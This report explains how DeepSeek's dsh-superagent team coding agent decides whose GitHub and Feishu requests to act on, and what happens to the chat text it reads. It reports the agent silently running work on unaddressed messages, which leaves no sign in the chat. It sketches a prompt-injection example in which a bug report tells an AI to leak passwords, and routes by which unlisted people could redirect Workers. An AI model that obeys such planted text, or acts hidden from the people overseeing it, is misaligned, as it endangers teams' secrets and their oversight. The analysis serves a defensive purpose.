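# Access control and chat monitoring in DeepSeek's dsh-superagent

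## What dsh-superagent is and how it works

dsh-superagent is an experimental coding agent from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, runs commands and writes changes with little step-by-step help from a person. Most such agents work for one developer at a time, but this one works for a team. It looks after a single repository (a project's code and its history) on GitHub, the site where many software teams keep their work, and it can also listen to Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app. People ask it for work in the places where they already talk to each other, and it answers them there.

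The press mostly calls dsh-superagent "Super-Agent". Cui Tianyi, who heads DeepSeek's product department, has explained that "super" here means "above", because a super-agent is a scheduling layer above the agents that do the work, whereas a subagent is a helper that an agent delegates work to. The explanation appears in *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, a hands-on test that the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) published on 1 December 2026.

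### Release and status

The agent comes from DeepSeek's Harness team, which builds DeepSeek Harness (dsh), an open-source framework that lets a language model use tools. DeepSeek says every capability in the framework, from the model to storage and scheduling, is a plugin that developers can swap. dsh-superagent is a package of these plugins.

On the evening of Saturday 31 October 2026, the team posted a long design article on its WeChat account. Its title, given in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026), translates roughly as "Exploring super-agent design: towards more autonomous agent systems". According to 雷峰网, the code had gone up on GitHub 24 minutes earlier, in a single commit. Chinese outlets reported the release immediately, and 爱范儿's *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026) is time-stamped 21:59 that night, Beijing time. English-language coverage began on 1 November.

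DeepSeek released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. Constantin (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* that DeepSeek describes the release as a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product". DeepSeek also warns that coding agents did much of the engineering and that bugs may remain, and outside users found a bug within hours.

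### The path of a request

"Trigger" is DeepSeek's term for any event that reaches the agent as input. For example, a developer who notices that a shop's order totals are slightly wrong can open a GitHub issue, a page for reporting one problem, and mention the agent's account in it, or she can write a chat message in Feishu. A reviewer's comment on code and the result of an automatic test can also be triggers.

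The host, the ordinary program around the language model, picks up the trigger by checking GitHub for new notifications every 60 seconds. It then compares the request against lists and rules that the team has written. Because the host enforces these, no message, comment or quoted document can expand what the agent is allowed to do (Pogorelec, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work*).

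If the request passes, the agent opens a task with its own session and working directory. A session is one continuous run of a model, with its own record of what has happened so far, and the working directory is the folder that holds the task's files. The model looks for the fault there, edits the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that waits on GitHub until someone reviews it and merges it into the project's main code. By default, people do the merging. The agent replies in the thread where the developer first asked. A thread is the series of events that belong to one chat topic or one pull request. A web panel lists anything that needs human attention.

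To test this path, 雷峰网's tester built a small restaurant-ordering program with six modules and twelve tests, planted bugs in it, and gave the agent its own GitHub account and an ordinary system user. The tester then opened five issues within six seconds, each mentioning the agent and covering one bug in one file. Three minutes later, the agent's database showed that it had read all five issues, but there was no acknowledgement, task in the panel or error message.

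The cause was a delay of about 20 seconds between an issue appearing and GitHub issuing its notification of the mention. If the host polls GitHub at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02, an issue opened at 12:00:50 produces a notification at about 12:01:10, too late for the 12:01 poll. The 12:02 poll finds the notification, but the host discards the issue because it accepts only those opened after the previous poll started. With a 20-second delay in a 60-second cycle, roughly a third of issues opened at random moments would be lost this way. Users had reported the loss of late notifications on the day of release, and on 3 November one of them posted a patch that makes the host look back five minutes further. When 雷峰网 published its test, only other users had replied to these reports.

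The tester repeated each request as a comment, timed to arrive just after a poll. This time five tasks started in parallel, and the last "ready to merge" reply arrived 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the last comment. All five pull requests passed acceptance tests that the agent had not seen, and each changed only the faulty file and its test file. Fixing five planted bugs in a toy program is easy, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle harder work. The lost requests are more instructive for anyone running the agent, because a team that gets no reply can't tell whether the host rejected a request or never picked it up.

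### Router and Worker

The path above looks simple because the design hides how the work is divided. Most coding agents tie one piece of work to one session. If a whole team's messages went into a single session, the model would have access to the full conversation, but it would handle jobs one at a time, and the details of each would clutter the context for the others. If every message opened a new session, many jobs could run at once, but each session would lack information about the others, and several might answer the same person.

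DeepSeek splits the work between two layers. The Router is always running. It talks to people, hands out tasks and tracks how the tasks relate. Each Worker carries out one task in its own session, with a full set of tools, and reports to the Router, which writes the replies. *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构* (李, 2026), a detailed summary of the design article, says the team finds that a lighter model is often good enough for the Router, while the Workers usually need the strongest one available. 雷峰网 followed this pattern in its test, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the Workers and the lighter V4.1-Flash for the Router.

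When the Router starts a Worker on a thread, the Worker subscribes to that thread, and an ordinary program sends it later events directly. Otherwise the Router would soon become a bottleneck, because it would have to pass on every later comment about every task. If the developer comments under the pull request that she would prefer a different fix, her comment goes straight to the Worker, which can change course. The Worker can hand comments outside its task back to the Router. Several Workers may subscribe to the same thread, which gives them a chance to detect that their work is about to conflict.

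The Router can still fall behind when many messages arrive together. It then handles everything that piled up during its last step in one call to the model. This adds little time, because the Router mostly reads long inputs and writes short outputs, and a model can process the text of many messages in parallel. The size of each batch is limited by how much text the model can take in and how many events it can judge accurately at once. DeepSeek considers one Router session enough for its own team at present. Splitting it into several would raise capacity but make the Router's memory less continuous.

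DeepSeek's published experiments measured completion time and token use (the amount of text the models processed) on synthetic workloads, but none of the reported measurements tested the access rules. *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI* (钱, 张 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team simulated a workplace with about 300 messages, some 20 of them requests for work, and ran each set-up five times. With the two-layer design, half the tasks finished within 12.4 minutes and 95 per cent within 15.7, while a conventional single session took 29.5 minutes to finish 95 per cent. The single session could have delegated work to subagents, but under a neutral prompt it did not in any of the five runs, so part of the gap may reflect how the model behaved when not told to delegate.

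Without subscriptions, the Router made about 30 per cent more decisions, and the text that the system re-read from its cache rose from 23.23 million to 31.77 million tokens. Handling events in batches cut the model's time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6. 李 points out that the design is faster and steadier but uses more tokens overall. The experiments did not assess the quality of real code.

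### The article, the internal version and the public code

Reports about Super-Agent often run together three things that differ in what they can do.

网易's *刚刚，DeepSeek公布下一代agent harness理念* (2026) reprints the opening of the design article and includes the team's notice that the text discusses architecture and does not describe existing features of DeepSeek Harness. The article's ambitious ideas include agents that would run in the cloud and keep their state in a database, so that work goes on after a developer shuts her laptop, and a separate watchdog that would look for tasks stuck in loops and try to repair them.

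DeepSeek also runs an internal version every day. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构*, it reproduces and fixes faults, responds to code reviews and helps develop DeepSeek Harness. It also acts on conversations in which nobody has addressed it. When an employee complains about a bug in a group chat, it tries to reproduce the bug in the background and looks for a fix. 钱 and colleagues describe this policy as silent reproduction and repair, under which the agent submits a fix only if it has confirmed the problem and found a simple solution, and otherwise stays quiet.

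Constantin reports that, according to the project's README file, the public code differs from the internal version and some of the article's ideas are not built yet. 雷峰网 went through the source module by module and found most of the scheduling, including the two layers, two-stage filtering of incoming events, subscriptions and support for several channels. The cloud arrangement and a watchdog that uses a model to judge progress were missing. The public code also gives the Router Bash, the tool for running commands on a computer, although the team writes in the article that the Router could do without it.

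For access control, the most important difference between the internal version of dsh-superagent and the public prototype is how they handle messages addressed to nobody. The internal version can monitor group chats and suggest solutions unprompted, as 雷峰网 points out, but the public prototype by default only records that it would have taken the job. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026) said the new open-source offering could monitor developers' group chats and suggest solutions "without being summoned". This is wrong about the prototype's default behaviour, though a team can change the setting to make it work that way.

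### Why a team's agent needs rules about people

DeepSeek designed dsh-superagent to save human attention. The team has observed that a person can usually keep up with only three to five active agent sessions at a time, so better models alone will not let one developer supervise twenty jobs. The agent's manual includes a rule to "take as little human attention as possible" and to give as much value as possible in return. DeepSeek also sees a danger that an agent acting for a whole team can waste the whole team's attention. For this reason, Constantin reports, the agent is meant to act only when someone asks or when one of the team's own rules allows it, according to the project's philosophy document.

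雷峰网 points out a drawback to this saving. People who no longer watch each Worker depend on the Router's reports of what the Workers are doing, and if the Router leaves something out, they could easily miss it. The web panel and the pull requests on GitHub give them some way to check, if they look.

Serving a team also raises two questions that a personal coding agent mostly avoids. The first is whose instructions the agent should follow. An agent in a developer's own terminal takes instructions from whoever is typing, and that person has normally logged in to the machine. In a group chat or on GitHub, the same instruction might come from the project's lead, a new intern, another bot or, if the repository is public, a stranger. In dsh-superagent, the host is responsible for telling these senders apart before work begins.

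The other is whose words the agent reads. A language model receives both instructions and information as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. For example, a bug report might describe a real fault and then include an instruction for any AI that reads it to copy the project's passwords into its reply. A list of names can stop the stranger who wrote that instruction from assigning work to the agent. It gives much less protection when an authorized colleague asks the agent to fix the bug, because the Worker then has to read the report.

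## Who may assign work to the agent

The host must check whether work is authorized before it opens a task. TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026) says the prototype "converts authorized requests into work items". A request can be authorized based on who makes it or where. Work that nobody requested needs a rule the team wrote beforehand.

### The admission decision

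In the earlier example of the shop whose order totals are slightly wrong, a message about the totals might reach the host from GitHub or Feishu. The rules Pogorelec reports then amount to the following procedure, although the code may run the checks in another order.

1. The host identifies the account that sent the message and the chat or part of GitHub where it appeared.
2. If the sender is an allowed user and asks the agent for work, the host accepts the request.
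3. If the sender is not on the list but mentions the agent in a scope that the team has opened, the host accepts that request too.
4. Otherwise, the agent assesses whether the message describes work that it should take on.
5. If it should, the outcome depends on the mode. By default, the agent only records that it would have accepted the work. In auto mode, it can accept it.

The list of allowed users is the simplest part. The host can check an account against it without consulting a model, so the result is the same however persuasive the message is.

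Opening a scope, such as a chat, lets anyone there assign work to the agent, so the team doesn't have to list people by name. Suppose customer support staff are usually the first to hear about wrong totals. The team could list each of them, or it could open the support chat. A new support worker could then ask for a fix the day she joins, without anyone editing a list. She has to mention the agent, which separates her request from the rest of the conversation.

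Team rules cover work that nobody asks the agent to do. In *详解Super Agent* (2026), the Chinese technology column 字母榜 compares the agent to a new employee whose manager first checks every plan and gradually allows more freedom. One team rule is DeepSeek's policy of silent reproduction and repair. According to 爱范儿, DeepSeek set it up in an internal user group, where it applies when someone reports a bug or discusses a change. In the case that DeepSeek published, the agent submitted a pull request with a fix while team members were still discussing solutions in the chat.

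Whoever wrote the policy, rather than anyone in that chat, assigned the work in advance for a whole class of messages. A person can therefore set off work without meaning to, for instance by complaining about a bug that the team has decided to leave alone until the next release.

A rule of this kind is also harder to enforce than a list, because it is written in ordinary language and, in DeepSeek's design, a model judges whether a message fits it. 字母榜 points out that a team can change the policy by changing one sentence of a prompt. This is convenient, but a careless sentence can let in far more work than the team intended. For example, "fix bugs reported in this chat" covers much more than "fix bugs reported in this chat if you can reproduce them and the fix is short". The host can guarantee that a list is enforced. With a prose rule, it can stop the agent from accepting anything while the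 default mode is on, but once the team has switched to auto mode, much depends on how well the model interprets the rule.

The design article also describes a finer control, in which a team could choose one of three settings for each source of messages. 李 lists these as responding only to explicit requests, treating messages as candidates for work, and ignoring the source. The shop's developers might treat messages in their own chat as candidates, limit the company-wide chat to explicit requests, and ignore a channel of automatic sales notices. It is unclear whether the public prototype offers all three settings. If auto mode applied to every source at once, a team could not try it in one small chat first.

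### What counts as an explicit request

Pogorelec gives an allowed user mentioning the agent as an example of an explicit request. She lists a message not addressed to the agent, a bot's message and a follow-up from an unlisted person as examples of requests that are not explicit.

In dsh-superagent, whether a request is "explicit" evidently depends on the sender's right to ask as well as the wording. Suppose the agent is already correcting the totals, and a support worker who is not on the list adds a follow-up comment to the pull request, "Please round the tax as well." The wording is direct, but dsh-superagent does not treat the comment as an explicit request.

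The only follow-ups Pogorelec includes in this group are from unlisted people, which suggests that an allowed user can add instructions to a running task without mentioning the agent again. This would fit DeepSeek's design, in which the Worker adjusts its work when a developer comments on a pull request. It is less clear what happens when an allowed user mentions the agent without wanting anything from it, as in "the agent broke this last week". A program can detect the mention, but deciding whether the sentence asks for work takes some understanding of language, and wrongly deciding that it does would start a task in any mode.

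### The recording default

When a request is not explicit, the agent by default only records what it would have done. For example, if a listed developer writes "the totals are a cent off again" to nobody in particular, the agent assesses the message and records that it would have accepted the work, but opens no task. Engineers often introduce automatic systems this way and call it "shadow mode". The new system makes decisions about real events, and people compare those decisions with their own before they let it act.

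A team loses little under the default. Explicit requests work in every mode, so any allowed user who sees the complaint can mention the agent and get the fix. The team only misses fixes that the agent would have made before anyone asked.

Pogorelec reports that DeepSeek advises reviewing the records before switching to auto mode. Antipov (2026), in *DeepSeek показала ИИ-диспетчера*, reports a similar recommendation to start with narrow permissions and keep human checks on critical operations.

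Reviewing the records is a good way to find items that the agent wrongly identified as work. These may include jokes, bugs that someone has already fixed, or complaints about another company's software. If most of the bad entries come from one chat, the team can exclude that chat. If most are of one type, such as feature ideas that the model mistook for bugs, the team can reword the rule and collect new records.

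It is much worse at finding work that the agent overlooked. Pogorelec says that the agent records the requests it would have accepted, and she mentions no record of those it would have turned down. Suppose that a real chat resembles DeepSeek's synthetic workplace, with 20 real requests among 300 messages, and that the agent records 25 messages, 16 of which are real requests. The reviewer can see that 9 of the 25 entries are wrong, an error rate of 36 per cent. To find the 4 requests that the agent missed, the reviewer would have to read the chat itself, or at least a random sample of it.

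A small set of records with no errors is weak evidence that the agent's error rate is low. If a share *p* of the agent's acceptances is wrong, and the entries are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* entries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 30 entries, this chance stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 9.5 per cent. A team that finds no errors in 30 entries therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, that nearly one in ten later acceptances will be wrong. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 entries with no errors, or 3,600 chat messages at the rate in the example above.

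The calculation also assumes that future messages will resemble past ones, but auto mode itself may change them. Once colleagues notice that a complaint can produce a pull request, some will complain more or phrase their complaints for the agent. They will also reply to tasks the agent started on its own, and it starts none while it is only recording. A new model or a reworded rule also makes the old records a less reliable guide, because the agent might no longer make the same decisions.

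Finally, the records cover only the decision to accept. No Worker has run, so a reviewer can't tell whether the fix would have been correct, what it would have cost or how many extra pull requests her colleagues would have received. To get some of this evidence without auto mode, an allowed user can pick a few recorded entries and explicitly ask the agent to do them.

### Six messages about the same bug

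The table below applies the rules to six messages about the shop's totals. It assumes that the team has written a rule telling the agent to fix simple bugs it can reproduce, and that the agent judges each message worth acting on. "Inferred" marks an outcome that follows from the reported rules but that no published account states for this case. "Unsettled" marks an outcome that can't be determined from the accounts.

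| Message | Default mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed user mentions the agent and asks for a fix | Accepts | Accepts |
| An unlisted support worker does the same in an opened scope | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) |
| The support worker does the same in an unopened scope | Does not accept (inferred); unsettled whether it records the request | Unsettled: might accept under the team's rule |
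| An allowed user complains about the totals without addressing the agent | Records, but does not accept | Accepts if the rule covers the complaint |
| An unlisted person adds a request to a running task | Records, but does not accept | Unsettled: might accept under the team's rule |
| A bot posts a report of a failed test | Records, but does not accept | Unsettled: might accept under the team's rule |

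Pogorelec reports that anyone in an opened scope can request work by mentioning the agent, and she gives no exception for either mode. The mention is marked as inferred only because she does not call it "explicit".

If the support worker makes the same mention in an unopened scope, the default mode should give her nothing, because she has no right to assign work there. In auto mode, however, the team's rule might cover the bug she describes, regardless of who reports it. She would then get the fix anyway, and the difference between opened and unopened scopes would shrink. Teams that want the list to still apply in auto mode would need a rule that also specifies whose reports count. DeepSeek's design allows for this, since 李 describes lists of users and bots among the checks that come before the model's judgement.

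The follow-up matters more than its place in the table suggests, because a running task already has a Worker with tools. If an unlisted person could redirect that Worker, she could use a colleague's legitimate request to get work done that she had no right to assign. For example, she might ask the Worker to remove a check on discounts while it is correcting the totals. In the design article, the system guards against this by filtering events before sending them to subscribed Workers, so it would check her comment against the lists before the comment could reach the Worker. The recording default in the public prototype suggests the same protection, but auto mode might let the comment through.

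A Worker often needs to receive the result of a failed test, because the failure may mean that the Worker's own change is faulty. GitHub can show a test result as a status on the pull request without a bot writing a comment. Pogorelec's rule concerns a bot's message and does not necessarily apply to such a status. A team can settle this point, and most of the other points, by sending each kind of message to a test repository and checking what the agent records.

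### Where the rules are weak

Opening a scope lets whoever controls its membership decide who can assign work to the agent. If any member of a Feishu group can invite others, any member can give a newcomer that right. Feishu also lets companies create groups with people from outside, such as customers and contractors. An outside member of an opened chat would seem to count as "anyone in it", unless the prototype makes an unreported exception for guests.

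People may also add members to a project chat without realizing that they are giving them access to a coding agent. A chat that starts with eight members may have sixty a year later. A list of names, by contrast, can go out of date when people leave. An employer can close a former employee's Feishu account, but a GitHub account usually belongs to the person and stays open after they leave the job. Unless someone removes that account from the list, a former colleague could keep asking the agent for work wherever she can still comment.

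On GitHub, it is less clear who is "in" a scope, because anyone with an account can normally file an issue or comment on one in a public repository. If the prototype counts everyone who can do this, opening a public project's issues would let any GitHub user assign work. If it counts only people with a formal role in the project, the risk is far smaller. A team with a public repository should find out which is true before opening anything there. The question matters less for a private repository, because outsiders cannot comment.

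The list of allowed users also doesn't stop someone who has stolen an allowed user's account, because the host checks accounts and cannot tell who is using them. The recording default offers no protection either, since the thief can make explicit requests. Antipov reports from the project's documentation that once the host has accepted a request, the Worker runs commands as an operating system user without asking for separate confirmation.

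How much a thief gains depends on which account is stolen. A developer's GitHub account often already has the right to change the code, so the agent mainly adds access to the machine it runs on, including any files and passwords its system user can read. A Feishu account normally gives no right to run code, but if its owner is an allowed user, the thief can have the agent run commands on that machine by sending a chat message. This is a reason to keep the list of allowed users short, to require two-factor login on both services and to give the agent a system user with few rights. The thief's request would at least appear in a thread under the owner's name, where the owner or a colleague might notice it.

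An outsider may not need to steal anything to reach the agent if an allowed user passes on the outsider's bug report. The protection then depends on how carefully that user reads the report, and a busy developer may spend only a few seconds on one that looks plausible.

### Trigger rules in other agents

GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Anthropic's Claude Code action, which also work in GitHub repositories, take most of their access rules from GitHub. Both companies revise their documentation often, and the rules described here date from 2025.

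Developers give Copilot work by assigning it an issue or mentioning it in a comment on a pull request. GitHub limited this to people with write access, the permission to change a repository's code, and stated that the agent never receives comments from anyone else. The Claude Code action runs inside GitHub's service for automated jobs and typically starts when someone mentions Claude in an issue or comment. Anthropic also required write access and excluded bots unless the team listed them. A team could change a setting to admit people without write access, but Anthropic labelled this risky and recommended it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as sorting issues.

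The Claude Code action also has a counterpart to dsh-superagent's team rules. A team can write a workflow, a file of instructions for GitHub's automation service, that starts the action on a schedule or when an event occurs. An ordinary program checks for the event, whereas in dsh-superagent's auto mode a model may have to decide whether an offhand remark amounts to a bug report. Relying on a model makes the agent more useful in a chat, where few people write in a fixed format, but it also makes the agent's decisions harder to predict.

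A good argument for relying on write access is that people who have it can already change the code, so letting them assign the same change to an agent gives them little new power over the project. The list also stays up to date through ordinary GitHub administration. dsh-superagent's separate list can be stricter, for example if a team leaves out interns who have write access. It can also be looser, if the team lists a designer who has no write access and so gives her a new power over the project. Some separate list is hard to avoid for an agent that takes requests in Feishu, because a chat account has no GitHub permissions.

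An opened scope is closest to the setting that Anthropic labelled risky, since both let people without write access start the agent. Anthropic advised restricting what the job can do in that case. That advice would also suit a team that opens a busy chat to dsh-superagent, but it is harder to follow if requests from that chat go to Workers with a full set of tools.

Anthropic's Claude Duet, an assistant still in preview, requires human approval at a different point from dsh-superagent. According to 字母榜, Duet reads e-mail and calendars and prepares work without waiting for a request, but needs approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. A person can then judge a finished draft, which is easier than judging from one chat message whether work is worth starting. However, the assistant has already read the material and used the tokens by the time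 anyone can refuse. By default, dsh-superagent requires a human decision before work starts, and a person normally decides whether to merge the code. Auto mode removes the first decision for any work that the team's rules cover.

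## What the agent reads in team chats and where the text goes

The agent reads a chat message before anyone decides whether work should start, so requiring that decision does not keep the message private. This is true even in the default mode, where the agent has to read messages to record which ones it would have accepted. When the shop's developer complains about the totals without addressing anyone, the agent doesn't reply or open a pull request, so her colleagues may assume that it ignored her. By then, her message may already be in the host's database and on the servers of the company that runs the model.

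In 雷峰网's test on GitHub, the host discarded five issues, but the agent's database still listed them as read. A chat message could leave the same kind of record. TechNode notes that Feishu is an optional source, so a team that connects only GitHub does not expose its chats this way.

### How a chat message reaches a model

Most messages in a busy group chat have nothing to do with the agent, and running every one through a large model would be slow and expensive. DeepSeek's design therefore filters messages in two stages. According to 李, the team borrowed the idea from computer systems that have a "fast path" and a "slow path". Fixed rules that need little compute handle the routine cases, and a slower, more flexible process handles the rest.

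In the first stage, ordinary code checks where the message came from, which group it appeared in, and whether its sender is on a list of users or bots. The code passes the developer's remark about the totals to a model only if the source is set to "candidate", and drops it if the setting is "explicit requests only" or "ignore".

In the second stage, the model decides whether the remark calls for action, using the surrounding conversation and policies the team has written in plain language. According to 字母榜, the model must judge whether someone is just grumbling or has found a real problem. Fixed rules are bad at telling these apart.

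The first stage protects privacy better than the second, but not completely. The host has to receive a message to check who sent it, and Feishu delivers the text together with the sender's identity. If the code then drops the message, a program on the team's machine has handled the text, but no model or model provider has received it. Once a message becomes a candidate, a model reads it, whether or not the agent then responds.

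The public prototype's default seems closer to "candidate" than to "explicit requests only", since in Pogorelec's account the agent assesses messages not addressed to it. A team that keeps the default mode because it sounds cautious therefore limits the agent's actions without limiting which messages it reads.

### The surrounding conversation

DeepSeek's design sends some of the conversation with each event because a short remark often makes no sense by itself. If the developer had written only "it's off again", a model would need the earlier messages to identify what "it" was.

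According to 李, the team first gave the model an identifier and a summary of the event, then added the identifiers of closely related items. After that, it added some nearby text, such as the first 50 characters of an item, the chat messages just before and after the event, and the message being replied to. For a code review comment, the nearby text comes from neighbouring comments in the same discussion. The system cuts off long passages but leaves a pointer so that the model can call a tool to read the rest.

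These limits exist to save space, because the team treats the amount of text a model can take in as a scarce resource. They do little for privacy, since fifty Chinese characters can hold a full sentence or two and many chat messages are shorter than that.

Including neighbouring messages also sends the model much more of a chat than the team might expect. Suppose a fraction *f* of the messages are candidates, scattered at random, and the filter includes one message on either side of each. A message is left out only if neither it nor either of its neighbours is a candidate, so the model receives a share of 1 − (1 − *f*)³ of the chat. If 20 per cent of the messages are candidates, that share is about 49 per cent. It would be lower if the candidates came in clusters, as they probably would, and higher if the filter also included replies from further back.

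It is unclear whether the system removes neighbouring messages from people the first stage would have ignored. If it does not, someone left off the list cannot prompt the agent to act, but a model may still read their messages.

The agent can also reach much older text. In the design, every trigger, thread and Worker session has its own identifier. When the model fetches one of these, the result includes the identifiers of related items, which it can also fetch. From a new chat message, for example, it could open the thread, follow a reference to the Worker that handled an earlier task there, and then open a code review that Worker took part in. 李 says this helps the Router recover information that no longer fits in its context.

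This kind of recall makes the agent more useful. If a developer asks in November why the shop rounds tax the way it does, the agent might find a discussion of it from March. But that discussion may have been in a smaller chat, among people who did not expect the whole team to see it. The agent is designed to feel like the same agent in every channel, and the Router can observe events from all of them. It is unclear how much of this mechanism the public prototype includes, or whether recall checks that the person asking was allowed to see the older thread. A team could test for such a check by posting a made-up fact in a private chat and then asking the agent about it from another chat.

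### Silent reproduction and repair

In an internal user group, DeepSeek used a policy of silent reproduction and repair, under which the agent can act on a message that nobody addressed to it. 字母榜 traces one such message, in which someone says that the project has a bug. The message passes the fixed rules, a model decides that it fits the policy, and the Router gives the task to a Worker. The Worker investigates in its own workspace, and the agent stays quiet unless a simple repair works.

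The team compares this to speculative execution, in which a processor does work that may not be needed and discards the result if it isn't. An agent that works this way saves people from reading about its failed attempts.

People in the chat don't learn that the agent acted on their conversation unless the repair succeeds. If ten complaints lead to three pull requests, a Worker may also have read the conversation and run commands for the other seven, without any sign of it in the chat. The discarded work still leaves records, because DeepSeek Harness logs its models' input.

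DeepSeek's own staff probably knew about the agent, since some of them were building it, but employees elsewhere might not. 字母榜, citing the prototype's documentation, reports that the agent stays quiet while it works and speaks only when it has a usable result, needs a decision or can't finish the task. DeepSeek treats every notification as a demand on people's attention. That is sensible for progress reports, but it means a team can't rely on newcomers noticing the agent from its behaviour. A pinned notice in the chat would inform them without interrupting anyone.

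### Where copies can end up

A single complaint about the shop's totals could leave copies in several places, each with different readers.

| Place | What it can hold | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Feishu | The original message and its replies | Members of the chat; ByteDance, under its contract with the company |
| The host's records | Incoming events, and work the agent would have accepted | Whoever runs the machine |
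| The session log of DeepSeek Harness | Everything the model sees, including text it fetches later | Whoever can open the log |
| The model provider | The text in each request, and possibly a copy of the session log | The provider, under its terms |
| GitHub | Pull requests, comments, code and test data | Anyone, if the repository is public |

The session log is the most complete of these. DeepSeek describes it as an "append-only" record of system prompts, reasoning, tool calls and their results, subagent scheduling, and any context the system adds. Developers can search the log and replay a session from it, which helps them work out why an agent made a mistake. But adding to an append-only log doesn't change its earlier entries, so if the developer deletes her message in Feishu, the copy in the log will probably remain.

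The full design would keep session records in a cloud database, although 爱范儿 reports that code and files could stay on the user's device. The public code lacks this cloud setup, so a team running the prototype presumably keeps the records on the machine that runs the host, or wherever it has configured the storage. Press accounts give no retention period for the prototype, so a team should assume that the records stay until someone deletes them, and should plan to delete any backups too.

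Chat text can spread furthest through pull requests. Someone in support might paste a customer's name and order into the chat to show how the totals went wrong, and a Worker might copy them into an automated test to keep the bug from returning. In a public repository, anyone could read them. Deleting the lines later would not help much, because Git keeps the earlier version and other people may already have copied the project. A pull request could also expose a security flaw that the team was discussing in private, since a public fix could reveal it to attackers before customers had installed the new version.

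The agent's replies could also reveal text from a private chat to a larger one if the Worker has drawn on that text. Reviewers therefore need to check the agent's work for confidential details as well as faulty code.

### Model providers and the session-log upload

Models in DeepSeek Harness are plugins, so a team can change which company receives its text. *DeepSeek Harness を fork して使っている話* (voluntas, 2026) describes the modified copy of the framework that the Japanese company Shiguredo uses. The framework's list of third-party model providers lacked Ollama Cloud, a service that runs models for its customers, so voluntas added it. Shiguredo's copy also shows the provider next to each model's name, because the names became confusing with several providers in use.

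dsh-superagent runs on the same framework and should therefore be able to use the same providers, though support in the framework does not guarantee that every model works well as a Router or Worker. 雷峰网's test used only DeepSeek's models. A team can also use one provider for the Router and another for the Workers. In that case both may receive parts of the same chat, because Workers subscribe to threads and get later messages directly.

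In October 2026, voluntas reported that DeepSeek Harness uploads session logs by default when it uses DeepSeek's official model service, called this rather scary, and turned it off in Shiguredo's copy. Teams that use this service may want to check the setting too. In *DeepSeek Harness Blamed for $1M Crypto Theft After Uploading Session Logs*, Faisal (2026) writes that, according to the project's documentation, a plugin that is on by default attaches up to 8 MiB of log data to every model request. Faisal also reports that a security researcher, ScarletKc, read the source code that came with one version, watched its network traffic, and found that the uploads contained conversation histories, system prompts, file contents, command results and information about local project folders.

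A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the limit of eight mebibytes allows about 2.8 million characters, or some 56,000 chat messages of 50 characters. Labels and other data in a log would reduce that number, but many months of a small team's chat could still fit into one request.

If DeepSeek also runs the model, it receives chat text even when the upload is off, because the model needs the text to answer. The upload sends additional data, such as older material that the model no longer needs and records of how the agent worked. Faisal also reports that if someone turns the upload off and later turns it on again, it resumes where it stopped, so it can send what the log recorded while it was off.

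The plugin drew wider attention on 29 November 2026, when 0xAA, founder of the cryptocurrency education group WTF Academy, described a theft from a friend's digital wallets. The victim had kept a private key in a local file that DeepSeek Harness had read, and said the losses were close to $1 million. Nobody has shown that the thief got the key through the session log, and DeepSeek had not commented publicly by 3 December.

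Both accounts are about DeepSeek Harness and do not mention dsh-superagent. But the prototype runs on that framework, so a team should not wait for evidence about the theft before checking whether its installation loads the upload plugin. The Router's log could contain months of conversation by people who have never used DeepSeek Harness.

### Who lets the agent into a Feishu chat

Feishu's permissions limit which messages a bot receives before any of the agent's filters apply. According to Feishu's developer documentation as of 2025, one permission gives a bot only the group messages that mention it. Another, 获取群组中所有消息 ("get all messages in groups"), gives it everything people write in the groups it belongs to. Feishu marks the second permission as sensitive and also requires it for fetching a group's earlier messages.

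The developer of an app requests these permissions, and an administrator of the company's Feishu account approves them. Someone must also add the bot to each chat, which ordinary members can often do unless the group's owner has restricted it. No step requires the other people in the chat to agree. An administrator who approves the broad permission with one small project chat in mind may not realize that it also covers every group the bot joins later.

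dsh-superagent has to receive unaddressed messages in Feishu to assess them, so it must need the broad permission. With only the narrow one, explicit requests should still arrive, but the agent could not record or act on remarks addressed to nobody in particular, and it would probably also lack the messages around each request. It is unclear how well the prototype runs with the narrow permission alone. That setup would be worth trying for a team that mainly wants to assign work from a chat, because the agent can't leak messages it never receives.

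### Rules on workplace monitoring

European data protection law applies whenever an employer's software processes messages from identifiable people, even if the team doesn't regard an agent that looks for bugs as monitoring. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until 2018, explained how the rules apply to employers in its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*. It asked employers to tell staff about monitoring, collect no more data than they need, and test whether a measure is proportionate before introducing it.

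Consent is a poor basis for an employer to rely on. An employee who fears annoying her manager can't freely refuse, so the Working Party considered consent highly unlikely to be valid at work. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, took a similar view in its 2020 guidelines on consent. Consent is also impractical in group chats. If one of twelve members refuses, the agent can hardly read the other eleven members' messages without also seeing replies that quote her.

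Most employers would therefore rely on what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls legitimate interests. The employer needs a real interest, such as fixing faults quickly, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people whose data is processed must not outweigh it. Necessity is the hardest condition to meet here, because any allowed user can already get a bug fixed by mentioning the agent. Reading the whole chat adds only the repairs that nobody would have asked for, or would have asked for later. That may be enough to justify reading a chat about bugs, but it would be much harder to justify reading a general chat where people also mention illnesses and family trouble.

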